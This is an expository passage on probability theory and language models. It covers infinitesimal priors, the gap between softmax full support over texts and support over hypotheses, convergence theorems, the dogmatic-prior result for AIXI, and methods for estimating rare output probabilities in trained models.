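Lewis and Skyrms tried to preserve regularity by allowing infinitesimal probabilities. An infinitesimal is greater than zero but smaller than $1/n$ for every positive whole number $n$. In the 1960s, the mathematician Abraham Robinson had shown how to extend the real numbers to the hyperreals, which include infinitesimals. If each point where the dart could land has an infinitesimal probability, then none has to have probability zero.

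Timothy Williamson objected in 2007 with an example of two fair coins, each tossed once a second forever, with the second coin starting one second after the first. Let $x$ be the probability that the first coin always lands heads, and $y$ the probability that it does so from its second toss onwards. The first toss is independent of the rest, so $x = y/2$. The second coin's tosses match the first coin's later tosses second by second, so its probability of always landing heads should also be $y$. But the second coin is also a fair coin tossed forever, so that probability should be $x$. Then $x = x/2$, so $x = 0$, even if infinitesimal probabilities are allowed.

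Defenders of infinitesimals can deny that Williamson's two coins have the same chance of an endless run of heads, but then the chance depends on when the tossing starts. *A Better Way of Framing Williamson's Coin-Tossing Argument* (2019) argues that the events Williamson equates differ in structure, and that a version of his argument that doesn't assume they share a structure also fails.

Hájek describes an "arms race" between defenders of regularity and their opponents. If defenders use hyperreal probabilities, an opponent can imagine a dart thrown at a line of hyperreal points, some of which will again need probability zero. Alexander Pruss proved that regularity fails whenever there are more possibilities than available probability values. Defenders can pick a larger number system for each problem, but no single system works for all of them. Hájek's earlier paper *What Conditional Probability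 Could Not Be* proves that every probability assignment has uncountably many trouble spots, which include infinitesimals as well as zeros, vague values and missing values.

Easwaran objects that nothing about a physical reasoner could determine which infinitesimal is the right one. If $\varepsilon$ is a candidate, so are $2\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon^2$. The argument assumes that physical facts determine a person's degrees of belief and that ordinary real numbers can describe those facts. Proving that a function from real numbers to infinitesimals exists requires the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain objects exist without giving a way to construct them. Easwaran thinks it implausible that the link between brains and beliefs requires anything of this kind.

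Ordinary evidence also cannot make a hypothesis probable if its prior is infinitesimal. An infinitesimal multiplied by any ordinary likelihood ratio is still infinitesimal, so the hypothesis would still have an infinitesimal probability after a billion heads. As Easwaran points out, only evidence that itself had an infinitesimal probability could make such a hypothesis probable. If the prior is an ordinary positive number, however small, ordinary evidence can in principle be enough.

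### Finite texts, including contradictory ones

The counting argument gives no reason to assign zero probability to finite texts. There are finitely many texts of each length, so one can list them all in order of length. Giving the first text a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on leaves none at zero. A softmax model also gives every finite text a nonzero probability. Infinite texts, however, are uncountable, so almost all of them must have probability zero under any model.

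Pruss (2019), in *Regularity*, applies similar reasoning to beliefs. A fixed language can plausibly describe only countably many situations, so some ordinary prior gives a positive probability to every possibility that a person or a language model could put into words. One can build such a prior by listing the descriptions that could be true, choosing one possible world that fits each, and giving those worlds weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. But this prior assigns probabilities to situations, whereas a softmax assigns them to descriptions.

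The probability of a text differs most clearly from a degree of belief in what it states when the text is a contradiction. A softmax gives a positive probability to "it is raining and it is not raining", although Cromwell's rule doesn't require this for contradictions. That number would break the addition rule if it were a degree of belief, but it is reasonable as a prediction about text, since people do write such sentences, often in discussions of logic. Hájek gives "Clinton is the number 17" as an example of a claim that logic alone doesn't exclude but that a rational person may still give probability zero. A softmax gives that text a positive probability too, as it does every string, so the positive probability is not evidence of any degree of belief in the claim.

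An ideal Bayesian can also give every possible next observation a positive probability, but for a different reason than a softmax does. Arbital notes that the sensible universal priors found so far, which cover an extremely wide range of hypotheses, never give a future observation a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because they always include some hypothesis on which the future differs from the past. A softmax gives positive probabilities because the exponential function is always positive, whatever the model has learned.

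### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

A prior can give every hypothesis on its list a positive probability and still leave out the truth. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) illustrates this with a food inspector who tests restaurant dishes for salmonella. The inspector assumes that each dish has a 1 percent chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20 percent chance in a careless one. All five dishes tested are positive. This is 3.2 million times more probable in a careless kitchen, so an inspector who began with even odds should be almost certain that the kitchen is careless. But even a careless kitchen would produce five positives only once in 3,125 visits, so the inspector considers that the test strips might be contaminated, which would make five positives certain.

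One way to prepare for such surprises is to add a catch-all hypothesis, which is true if every other hypothesis on the list is false. Giving it a positive probability satisfies Cromwell's rule. However, "none of the above" implies no particular probability for five positive tests, so Bayes' rule can't update the catch-all's probability. Shimony discussed the idea in 1970 and suggested not giving the catch-all a numerical prior.

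The philosopher John Earman described the catch-all as a reserve from which each new theory gets its starting probability. He was dissatisfied with this because later theories would get less and less, regardless of their merits. If the reserve begins at 10 percent and each new theory takes half of what remains, the tenth gets about 0.01 percent.

Wenmackers and Romeijn's open-minded Bayesianism represents the catch-all by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, it splits off from the catch-all, and a second updating rule keeps the ratios among the old hypotheses unchanged, so the careless kitchen would remain 3.2 million times more probable than the careful one. Evidence already collected can also support the new hypothesis. If the inspector retroactively gives contaminated strips a prior of 1 percent and splits the rest evenly between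 the two kitchens, the five positives make contamination about 63 times more probable than a careless kitchen.

Counting old evidence this way is risky because people can keep inventing false hypotheses that fit the existing data perfectly. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that the proposal loses the usual Bayesian guarantee of converging on the true hypothesis, and offers a version that keeps a form of it. That version makes old evidence neutral towards a new hypothesis, so the five positives would not raise the probability of contaminated strips, and the inspector would have to test more dishes.

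In both versions, a positive probability for the unknown has no effect until someone formulates a specific hypothesis, and incorporating it requires a step that Bayes' rule doesn't provide. A softmax allows a language model to write a hypothesis that nobody has written before, but it doesn't ensure that the model will do so or that its later predictions will take the hypothesis into account.

In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) recommend model checking as a safeguard outside the prior. The statistician simulates data from the fitted model and looks for systematic differences from the real data. They point out that an idealised Bayesian reasoner is certain that one of its hypotheses is exactly true, while working scientists rarely believe this of their models. In social science, they say, all the models in use are false. Comparing the models'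 probabilities can't reveal this, because those probabilities always add up to 1. The inspector could have checked the model this way before thinking of the test strips, since five positives would be unusual in data simulated for either kitchen.

Their example is a study of income and voting in the United States. The first model let some states lean more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the survey data showed that it fitted badly, so the researchers let the effect of income vary by state. They found that the voting gap between rich and poor was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi. When they added ethnic groups, this model also failed, so they expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of the models was true.

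Developers can check a language model in a similar way, by comparing its samples with real text or measuring its loss on new data. The softmax helps somewhat because it keeps the loss finite. But a high loss shows only that the model predicts badly, and developers still have to find out what it is missing.

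## Theorems showing that full support over texts is not full support over hypotheses

A softmax model has full support over texts, meaning that it gives every finite text a positive probability. But learning depends on support over hypotheses, meaning which hypotheses get positive probability. The observer who was certain that a coin was fair had full support over runs of tosses but only one hypothesis, and so learned nothing from 20 heads. Several theorems explain how a predictor can have full support over texts and still fail to learn, and what it needs in order to learn.

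### Two ways to weight every sequence

From 1942 until 1970, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked on inductive logic, which aims to measure how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that he required regularity, meaning that every complete description of a finite world gets a positive probability. He thought a theory that required only regularity would be "very weak".

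For example, suppose a predictor gives each of the 16 possible results of four coin tosses, from HHHH to TTTT, a probability of 1/16. After three heads, only HHHH and HHHT are left, and they have equal weight, so the probability of heads on the fourth toss is 1/2. In longer runs, too, the two possible continuations have equal weight however many heads have come up.

Carnap proposed spreading the probability evenly over the possible numbers of heads instead. With four tosses there can be anything from zero to four heads, so each number gets 1/5, which the sequences with that many heads share equally. HHHH is the only sequence with four heads and keeps its whole 1/5. HHHT shares its 1/5 with three other sequences and gets 1/20. After three heads, the probability of another is therefore

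$$\frac{1/5}{1/5 + 1/20} = \frac{4}{5}.$$

After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, this method gives heads a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$, a formula that Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. After 20 heads in a row, Laplace's rule gives 21/22, or about 0.955, while the equal-weight predictor still gives 0.5.

Both predictors give every sequence a positive probability, but the one that never learns stays further from zero. It gives each of the 16 possible sequences of four tosses a probability of 1/16, while Laplace's rule gives some of them only 1/30. No predictor can give all 16 sequences more than 1/16, because their probabilities must add up to 1. So a predictor whose smallest probability was as large as possible would never learn anything.

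A softmax can implement the equal-weight predictor exactly. If all its logits are equal in every context, each token's probability is always one divided by the vocabulary size.

### Reading a prior off the predictions

Neither of these predictors refers to the coin's bias. Each just assigns probabilities to sequences, as a language model does. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that such a predictor can still have a prior over biases built into it. De Finetti's theorem covers predictors that are exchangeable, meaning that they give the same probability to any two sequences with the same number of heads, whatever the order. If an exchangeable predictor covers runs of any length, there is exactly one distribution $\mu$ over the bias $\theta$ for which every sequence with $k$ heads in $n$ tosses has probability

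$$\int_0^1 \theta^k (1-\theta)^{n-k} \, d\mu(\theta).$$

The predictor therefore behaves exactly like a Bayesian who thinks the coin has some fixed bias and whose prior over that bias is $\mu$.

The probabilities of one head and of two heads in a row identify the equal-weight predictor's prior. The probability of one head is the average of $\theta$ under $\mu$, and the probability of two is the average of $\theta^2$, so the variance of $\mu$ is the second probability minus the square of the first. For the equal-weight predictor, this is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, so its prior puts all its weight on a bias of exactly 1/2. For Laplace's rule, it is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, which is the variance of a uniform distribution from 0 to 1. The observer who considered every bias equally likely had this uniform prior, and Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) derive Laplace's rule from it in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal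 Induction*.

So a predictor that gives all 16 sequences equal probability is certain that the coin is fair. It has a dogmatic zero for every range of biases that excludes 1/2, even though none of the 16 probabilities is zero.

De Finetti's theorem doesn't apply to ordinary text, because shuffling the words of a sentence changes its probability. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, uses a more general approach that treats a hypothesis as a set of infinite sequences. "All ravens are black", for example, is the set of all sequences of observations that never include a raven of another colour. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that the probabilities of finite strings determine the probability of every measurable set of infinite sequences. Any predictor of infinite sequences therefore gives each such hypothesis a probability, which can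 be zero even if every finite string has positive probability.

Neth calls a predictor "open-minded" if it gives every finite string a positive probability. By this definition, the equal-weight predictor is open-minded.

### What learning requires

Let $P$ be the process that generates the data and $Q$ the predictor. The softmax guarantees that $Q(x) > 0$ for every finite sequence $x$. A slightly weaker condition requires only that $Q$ be positive on every finite sequence that $P$ can produce, and Leike calls it "extremely weak". This condition meets Lewis's demand about evidence but does not determine what the predictor will learn from that evidence.

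In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that a stronger condition, absolute continuity, is enough for learning. It requires that for every set $A$ of infinite sequences,

$$P(A) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; Q(A) > 0.$$

The condition requires that the predictor not assign zero probability to any claim that has a positive probability of being true, including claims about the infinite future. If it holds, then with probability 1 the largest disagreement between $P$ and $Q$ about any such claim, given the data so far, shrinks to zero. For a predictor that gives every finite sequence positive probability, the condition is also necessary for this agreement.

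Leike gives an example with two biased coins, one that lands heads a third of the time and one that lands heads two thirds of the time. Both give every run of $n$ tosses a probability of at least $1/3^n$. But the claim that at most half the tosses are heads in the long run has probability 1 under the first coin and 0 under the second. A predictor that assigns probability 1 to the wrong coin will never converge to the right coin's probabilities, even though it gives every finite run of tosses a positive probability.

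The ratio $Q(x)/P(x)$ shows how far the predictor's probability for $x$ falls below the true probability. In the table, the coin has two heads, so $P$ gives every run of heads a probability of 1, and the ratio equals the probability the predictor gave to the run.

| Predictor | Ratio after $n$ heads | After 20 | After 1,000 | Heads on toss 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that the coin is fair | $1/2^n$ | 0.00000095 | about $10^{-301}$ | 0.5 |
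| Laplace's rule | $1/(n+1)$ | 0.048 | 0.001 | 0.955 |
| Began at 1 to 1,000 on two heads | just above 1/1,001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.9995 |

The ratio in the last row never falls below 1/1,001, the prior this observer gave to the truth. Game theorists say such a predictor has a "grain of truth", and it satisfies Blackwell and Dubins's condition. Under Laplace's rule the ratio tends to zero, but slowly. Leike reports that if the ratio shrinks more slowly than any exponential, the predictor's forecasts of the next few observations will be inaccurate only a vanishing share of the time. If the ratio shrinks exponentially, as it does for the observer who is certain that the coin is fair, there is no such guarantee.

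The softmax formula guarantees only that every token has a positive probability at each step. If the logits are bounded, a text's probability has a positive lower bound, but this bound shrinks exponentially with the text's length, so it doesn't rule out a model that never learns.

These theorems concern infinite sequences, while real prompts are finite. Over a fixed number of tosses, the equal-weight predictor does have a grain of every truth. For 20 tosses, its probabilities match those of a Bayesian who gives "all heads" a prior of $1/2^{20}$ and spreads the rest evenly over the other sequences. But after 19 heads, this Bayesian still gives "all heads" a probability of only one half. That probability reaches 1 only after the twentieth head, when there are no tosses left to predict. Any softmax model has a grain of truth in this sense for texts of limited length, but that alone doesn't ensure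 that the grain will improve its predictions before the text ends.

A grain of truth can also be hard to arrange on purpose. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) discusses agents that have to predict each other, so each agent's hypotheses must include a world containing other agents that are predicting it. The paper describes meeting this condition as a central and non-trivial challenge, and needs a special mathematical construction to do so.

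### Weight near the truth

Laplace's rule fails Blackwell and Dubins's condition for every coin. Its prior gives each exact bias zero probability, so it gives zero probability to the claim that the long-run share of heads is exactly 0.7, even when that is true. Yet its forecasts for the next toss converge to the coin's true probability of heads. A 1965 theorem by Lorraine Schwartz explains why some prior weight near the truth is often enough.

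Nearness here means Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence of a hypothesis from the truth is the average, over data that the true process generates, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the hypothesis's probability. It is zero if the two agree and positive otherwise. *A Bayesian approach to functional regression* (2023) gives Schwartz's condition in symbols. For a prior $\Pi$ and a true distribution $p_0$, it is

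$$\Pi\big(\{\theta : D(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) < \varepsilon\}\big) > 0 \quad \text{for every } \varepsilon > 0.$$

The prior must put some weight inside every neighbourhood of the truth, however small. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) notes that the theorem also needs an assumption about testing, roughly that the data can distinguish the truth from distant alternatives. Under these conditions, the posterior probabilities concentrate around the truth as the number of independent observations grows.

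For a two-headed coin, the divergence of bias $\theta$ is $-\ln \theta$. Biases above about 0.990 have a divergence below 0.01, and the uniform prior gives them a total probability of about 1 percent. Smaller neighbourhoods of the truth also have positive probability, so Laplace's rule meets the condition. The observer who is certain that the coin is fair puts all the prior weight on a bias whose divergence is $\ln 2$, or about 0.693, and so fails the condition.

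An older theorem by Joseph Doob applies to any prior. As *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) explains, Doob proved that under mild conditions a prior leads to the truth, except for a set of possible truths to which that prior gives probability zero. This set can be very large. For an observer who is certain that the coin is fair, it contains every other bias, so the theorem holds trivially. The same paper gives an example in which no prior can meet Schwartz's condition, and argues that the condition "cannot be the whole truth" about when learning succeeds.

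*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* analyzes a prior that gives half its weight to the hypothesis that the coin has two heads and half to the even spread. After $n$ heads, the probability of tails on the next toss is $1/(n+2)^2$, compared with $1/(n+2)$ under the even spread alone. After 20 heads, that is 1 in 484 instead of 1 in 22, and the probability that the coin has two heads is about 0.955 instead of zero.

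### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

If the prior has no weight near the truth, more data can make predictions worse. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (Müller, Hollmann and Hutter, 2024) illustrates this with a fair coin and a reasoner who considers just two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads with probability 0.3 or with probability 0.6. This is misspecification, in which the true hypothesis is not among those considered.

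Suppose the reasoner starts with even odds. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.6 over 0.3 by 0.6/0.3 = 2, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.7 = 4/7. One head and one tail together multiply the odds by 8/7. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds are

$$\left(\tfrac{8}{7}\right)^{50} \approx 794 \text{ to } 1.$$

The reasoner predicts the next toss by averaging 0.3 and 0.6, weighted by their current probabilities. The prediction starts at 0.45. After 10 tosses with 5 heads, it is 0.498, almost exactly the true value of 0.5. It then rises to 0.538 after 20 tosses with 10 heads and to 0.5996 after 100 tosses with 50 heads. The prediction was most accurate around the tenth toss, and the reasoner has since become confident in the wrong value, 0.6.

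Every possible sequence of tosses had a positive probability throughout, because both hypotheses allow heads and tails. The reasoner could also have predicted exactly 0.5, the right value, by putting one third of the weight on 0.3 and two thirds on 0.6. But Bayes' rule assumes that one of the hypotheses is true, so it shifts weight toward the single best hypothesis rather than the best blend. The weights move past the blend that predicts 0.5 and don't return to it.

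The divergences determine how quickly the mistake happens. A bias of 0.6 diverges from the fair coin by 0.020 nats per toss, and a bias of 0.3 by 0.087. The difference of 0.067 nats per toss adds up over 100 tosses to about 6.7 nats of evidence for 0.6 over 0.3, a likelihood ratio of about 794 to 1.

A small positive prior on the fair coin would have prevented this. If that prior had been one in a thousand, 1,000 tosses with 500 heads would have made the fair coin more than a million times as probable as the 0.6 hypothesis.

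### When a near neighbour is good enough

A defender of the two-hypothesis reasoner could reply that 0.6 isn't a bad answer. Its divergence of 0.020 nats adds only about 3 percent to the loss of 0.693 nats per toss that even a perfect predictor of a fair coin would incur. Scientists rarely have the exact truth among their hypotheses either, and they get by with good approximations.

The reply is stronger for language models with a large range of logits. A bounded softmax model can't give positive probability to the law that a coin lands heads forever, but its predictions can be so close to the law's that nobody could tell them apart in any realistic amount of text.

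How accurate a prediction needs to be depends on what it is for. If a coin is fair, the probability of at most 50 heads in the next 100 tosses is about 54 percent, but a reasoner who is certain that the chance of heads is 0.6 puts it at about 3 percent. The reasoner is off by only 0.1 on each toss, yet assigns probability 0 to the claim that fewer than 55 percent of tosses will be heads in the long run, when the true probability is 1.

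Neth cites a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart about disagreement between two reasoners. If one reasoner's prior is not absolutely continuous with respect to the other's, the first prior must give positive probability to polarisation, in which the two reasoners see the same growing body of evidence and their disagreement rises towards its maximum.

Divergence is also an average, so it can be small even when a model is badly wrong about a rare event. If a disaster has a chance of one in a million per observation and a model puts it at one in a billion, the divergence is only about 0.000006 nats, and training on average loss would barely penalise the error. Anyone who used the model to decide how much to spend on preventing the disaster would underestimate the risk by a factor of a thousand.

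### The dogmatic prior

Unlike the reasoners discussed so far, who could not influence their data, an agent partly determines what evidence it gets through its actions, so its prior can be dogmatic in practice without containing any zeros. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

AIXI receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each action. Its prior gives positive weight to every environment in a very large class that includes all computable ones. It always takes the action with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards for less. Leike and Hutter show that for nearly any behaviour, some prior of this kind will make AIXI stick to it.

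Their construction begins with an ordinary prior of this kind and the mixture $\xi$ of environments that it defines. Next, they pick any policy $\pi$ that a computer program could carry out, such as "do nothing". They then define a new environment $\nu$, which behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever departs from $\pi$, its reward in $\nu$ is zero forever after. They call this hell. Finally, they mix the two in the ratio of 1 to $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number:

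$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

The new mixture still gives positive weight to every environment in the class because one of its components, $\xi$, does. But for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent is about 99 percent sure that it lives in $\nu$.

While the agent does nothing, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same observations, so the likelihood ratio between them stays at 1 and the agent remains 99 percent sure of $\nu$ however long it waits. Suppose it expects an average reward of 0.3 from continuing to do nothing. If it acts, it expects hell with a probability of 0.99, so its expected average reward is at most 0.01, even with a perfect reward of 1 in the remaining cases. It therefore does nothing, and will consider acting only if the expected reward from doing nothing falls to 0.01 or below.

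If the agent acted once and then received any reward above zero, the probability of $\nu$ would immediately drop to zero. Unlike someone with a dogmatic zero, the agent would update on this evidence, but it never sees it because its prior makes looking for it seem too dangerous.

AIXI can behave arbitrarily badly. In a task that gives one unit of reward for each correctly predicted bit, it can get stuck on a policy that is right only a third of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. With a row of slot machines, it can keep playing any machine that pays something. It learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not what would happen if it acted differently.

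This is a proof that bad priors exist, and Leike and Hutter call the prior they use unnatural. They have no evidence that any actual system has one. Still, the result applies to Bayesian agents well beyond AIXI, and it means positive weight on every hypothesis can't guarantee sensible behavior. An agent that cares only about its next reward is unaffected, since a threat about the distant future doesn't deter it.

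Extra exploration also helps, but an agent that explores enough to escape every such trap must sometimes take actions it believes are very likely to be disastrous. Leike later showed that an agent can escape by Thompson sampling, in which it draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that environment were real. It would occasionally draw an environment without the threat of hell and try something new.

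A language model that samples its actions from a softmax has a similar advantage over AIXI, because the softmax gives every action a positive probability, so the model will sometimes depart from its usual policy by chance. The smaller the probabilities of these departures, the longer the first one will take on average.

### Hypotheses that no program computes

AIXI's prior is based on one that Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, which is the best-known attempt to take every reasonable hypothesis into account. It gives a string $x$ the probability

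$$M(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-|p|},$$

where the sum runs over the programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$, and $|p|$ is the length of the program in bits. One can think of it as the chance that a computer running a random program will print $x$. Every finite string has a positive probability, since there is always some program that simply contains the string and prints it out.

Solomonoff's prior therefore has full support over finite strings, just as a softmax model does, but its hypotheses are all computable in a broad sense. They can include an infinite universe, because a program can run forever and produce an endless sequence, but they exclude any universe that no program could reproduce, which was Bostrom's other example.

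Leike gives the example of a coin whose bias is a number $r$ whose digits no program can calculate. The true process gives probability 1 to the claim that the long-run share of heads is exactly $r$, while Solomonoff's prior gives it zero. The prior never fully agrees with the true process, but it still predicts the tosses well because there are computable biases arbitrarily close to $r$. Not every incomputable process is guaranteed to have such close computable approximations.

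Solomonoff's prior is incomputable, so no actual machine can use it. Hilary Putnam proved in 1963, and Neth explains, that every computable predictor of zeros and ones gives probability zero to some computable infinite sequence. We can construct such a sequence by writing down, at each step, the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. The predictor never gives the next bit a probability above one half, so it gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero.

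A language model with fixed weights is a computable predictor, so one can do the same to it by always adding the token it considers least likely. The model would give a positive probability to every finite stretch of this text but would never learn the rule behind it. A program that generates the text has to contain a copy of the model, so nobody is likely to come across such a text by accident. But its existence means that no language model can have full support over computable hypotheses, whatever its output function. Neth concludes that Bayesians can expect to converge only if they share substantive assumptions about the world.

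### Writing a sentence and believing it

Bostrom's AI gave zero probability to an infinite universe and so could never accept one. A softmax model always has a positive probability of writing "the universe is infinite", but this doesn't prove that it is free of the same fault. A softmax with equal logits is a counterexample. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it writes any particular five-token sentence with a probability of $10^{-25}$, so it is as likely to write that the universe is infinite as that it is finite. Reading every astronomy paper ever published wouldn't change these probabilities.

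The opposite is also possible. If developers masked the word "infinite" so that the model never wrote it, the sentence would have a probability of exactly zero, but the model could still answer every other question as an astronomer who believed in an infinite universe would.

For a positive probability of writing the sentence to reflect a hypothesis, the model's predictions would have to contain that hypothesis as a component. In the simplest case, they would be a weighted average,

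$$Q(x) = w\,P_{\text{infinite}}(x) + (1-w)\,P_{\text{other}}(x),$$

where $P_{\text{infinite}}$ gives the probabilities of texts if the universe is infinite and $w$ is the prior. A formula of this kind always exists for texts of limited length, as it did for the 20 coin tosses, so $w$ must also be large enough to matter before the text runs out. Nobody can write down $P_{\text{infinite}}$ for real text, which leaves indirect tests.

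One test is to give the model evidence that the universe is infinite and check whether every wording of that claim becomes more probable. The evidence should not just repeat the claim, because a prompt full of the word "infinite" could make the sentence more likely even if the prompt argued against it. The model's answers to related questions should change too. If it now writes that the universe is infinite but still gives a finite number for all the galaxies in it, it has raised the probability of a sentence without raising the probability of the hypothesis. If the model advises on decisions, its advice should also change wherever it depends on the size of the universe.

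Even a model that passed such tests might not have a prior in the full Bayesian sense. Neth says that what makes it true that an agent has a particular prior is "a difficult question", and suggests that a physical agent can only represent and act on computable priors. But the tests would at least show how the model responds to evidence. The softmax formula guarantees nonzero probabilities both for a model that would pass all of them and for one whose predictions never change.

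## Measurements of very small probabilities in trained models

Whether a positive probability is any better than zero depends on how small it is and how much evidence or how many samples someone can collect.

### How much evidence a small prior needs

The base-2 logarithm of a likelihood ratio measures evidence in bits, so each head is one bit of evidence for the two-headed coin. A prior of $10^{-12}$ needs about 40 bits to reach even odds. Weaker evidence takes longer. If a coin really lands heads 60 percent of the time, each flip supplies on average

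$$0.6\log_2\frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.4\log_2\frac{0.4}{0.5} \approx 0.029 \text{ bits}$$

in favour of that bias over a fair coin, so 40 bits take about 1,370 flips. If the coin lands heads 51 percent of the time, they take about 138,000.

The best argument for positive priors is a bound on how much a small one can cost. Suppose that $Q$ is a Bayesian mixture that gives a hypothesis $P$ a weight of $w$. The other hypotheses in the mixture can only add to the probability of a text $x$, so $Q(x) \ge w P(x)$. Taking logarithms gives

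$$-\log Q(x) \;\le\; -\log P(x) + \log\frac{1}{w}.$$

The left side is the mixture's total cross-entropy loss on the text. However long the text is, this loss exceeds that of $P$ by at most $\log(1/w)$, which is 40 bits for a weight of $10^{-12}$. Over a million tokens, that averages 0.00004 bits per token. If $w$ is zero, the right side is infinite and there is no such bound. For example, each head adds one more bit to the loss of the observer who is certain that the coin is fair, relative to the loss of the two-headed hypothesis.

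The bound only starts to help once the observer with a zero has lost more than 40 bits, so a prior of $10^{-12}$ that the coin has two heads is effectively zero for an experiment of 20 tosses but not for one of 60. Language models face a similar limit because their context window caps how much text they can take in at once. With one token per flip, a window of 100,000 tokens is more than long enough to detect the 60 percent coin from a prior of $10^{-12}$, but not the 51 percent coin.

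The bound applies to a language model only if its predictions behave like such a mixture, which a softmax doesn't ensure.

### How many samples a small probability needs

If an output has probability $p$, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ independent samples is $1-(1-p)^n$. This reaches one half at about $0.69/p$ samples, or $7 \times 10^{11}$ for an output with a probability of $10^{-12}$. Making an output a thousand times less probable multiplies the number of samples needed by a thousand, whereas making a prior a thousand times smaller adds only about 10 bits to the evidence needed to overcome it.

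Sampling reveals little about how improbable an unseen output is. If an output doesn't appear in $n$ samples, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its probability is the $p$ that solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which is about $3/n$. Wu and colleagues give the example of a question that a model never answers correctly in 8,192 attempts. The model's chance of success is probably below 0.00037, but it could be $10^{-4}$, $10^{-12}$ or zero.

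Multiplying a particular text's token probabilities gives the probability of that text, so no sampling is needed. Measuring the probability of a behaviour is harder when many different texts could express it, or when it appears only in response to unusual prompts.

Whether a probability is effectively zero also depends on how widely people use the model. Behaviour with a probability of one in a million per query will probably not appear in a test of a few thousand queries, but it should occur about 1,000 times in a billion queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such cases from small tests. They estimate the probability that the model's response to each test query shows the unwanted behaviour, then use the ten highest values to extrapolate the maximum for a larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the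 risk of misuse across 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that the pattern among the ten highest values continues at the more extreme values that the test did not reach.

### Whether the tail is accurate

A probability can be positive and still far from the right value. This is hard to check for ordinary text because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by using artificial languages. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million English sentences and treated its output as a language whose probabilities they could calculate exactly. Then they trained other networks on a million sentences of this language and compared the networks' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 new sentences.

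The networks gave most of the new sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was worse for rarer sentences. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the error, but the improvement levelled off. To find out which sequences received the missing probability, LeBrun and colleagues garbled the test sentences, making up to 30 random token swaps, deletions, insertions or replacements in each. The networks gave the heavily garbled versions too much probability.

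The paper illustrates the difference with two strings that have probably never appeared in English. One is about a park pond filled to the brim with Diet Coke, and the other is word salad. A softmax gives both a positive probability, but a good model should give the first a much higher one, and these networks didn't separate such strings sharply enough. The networks were small by current standards and learned a language generated by a GPT-2 model, so the size of the error may differ for real English.

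*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) explains why larger models improve on this only slowly. Language has a heavy tail, meaning that many rare items together make up a substantial share of text. However much data a model trains on, it will see some items only once. The paper studies a simple model that only counts tokens, and assumes that the $i$th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 1.5 and the vocabulary is unlimited, the share of the data that consists of tokens seen only once falls as the cube root of the amount of data. Cutting that share to a tenth therefore takes 1,000 times as much data.

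A model has to give rare tokens some probability to fit the data, so it sometimes generates one. It then has to continue from a context unlike those it has learned to handle, and its later predictions can become erratic. Truncated sampling prevents some of these errors by setting the lowest probabilities to zero.

### Estimating how often a rare token ranks first

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set the temperature to zero, so that the model always outputs its top-ranked token, and measured how often a particular token ranks first when the input is random. This frequency differs from the token's softmax probability and can be exactly zero. For example, a token could have a softmax probability of 1 percent on every input and never rank first. Another could have a probability of 90 percent on one input in a billion and almost none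 on the rest, so it would rank first only on that rare input.

Researchers tested methods for estimating very small probabilities on three small Transformers, with one, two and four layers. They used eight sources of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code, and ran each model on $2^{32}$ inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each source to get reference values. They then picked 256 tokens per source whose probability of ranking first was between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually find no input on which a given token ranked first.

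Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the target token more likely and then corrects for the alteration. If the altered distribution makes an input 10,000 times more common, each success on that input counts as one ten-thousandth of a success. The simpler method chooses each input token separately, according to how much it tends to raise the target's logit. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the logit together.

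Importance sampling has to find an input that produces the target output. Wu and Hilton point out that this is sometimes infeasible even when the probability is easy to estimate. For example, nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output of a good cryptographic hash function, but we can estimate that output's probability by treating the function's outputs as random.

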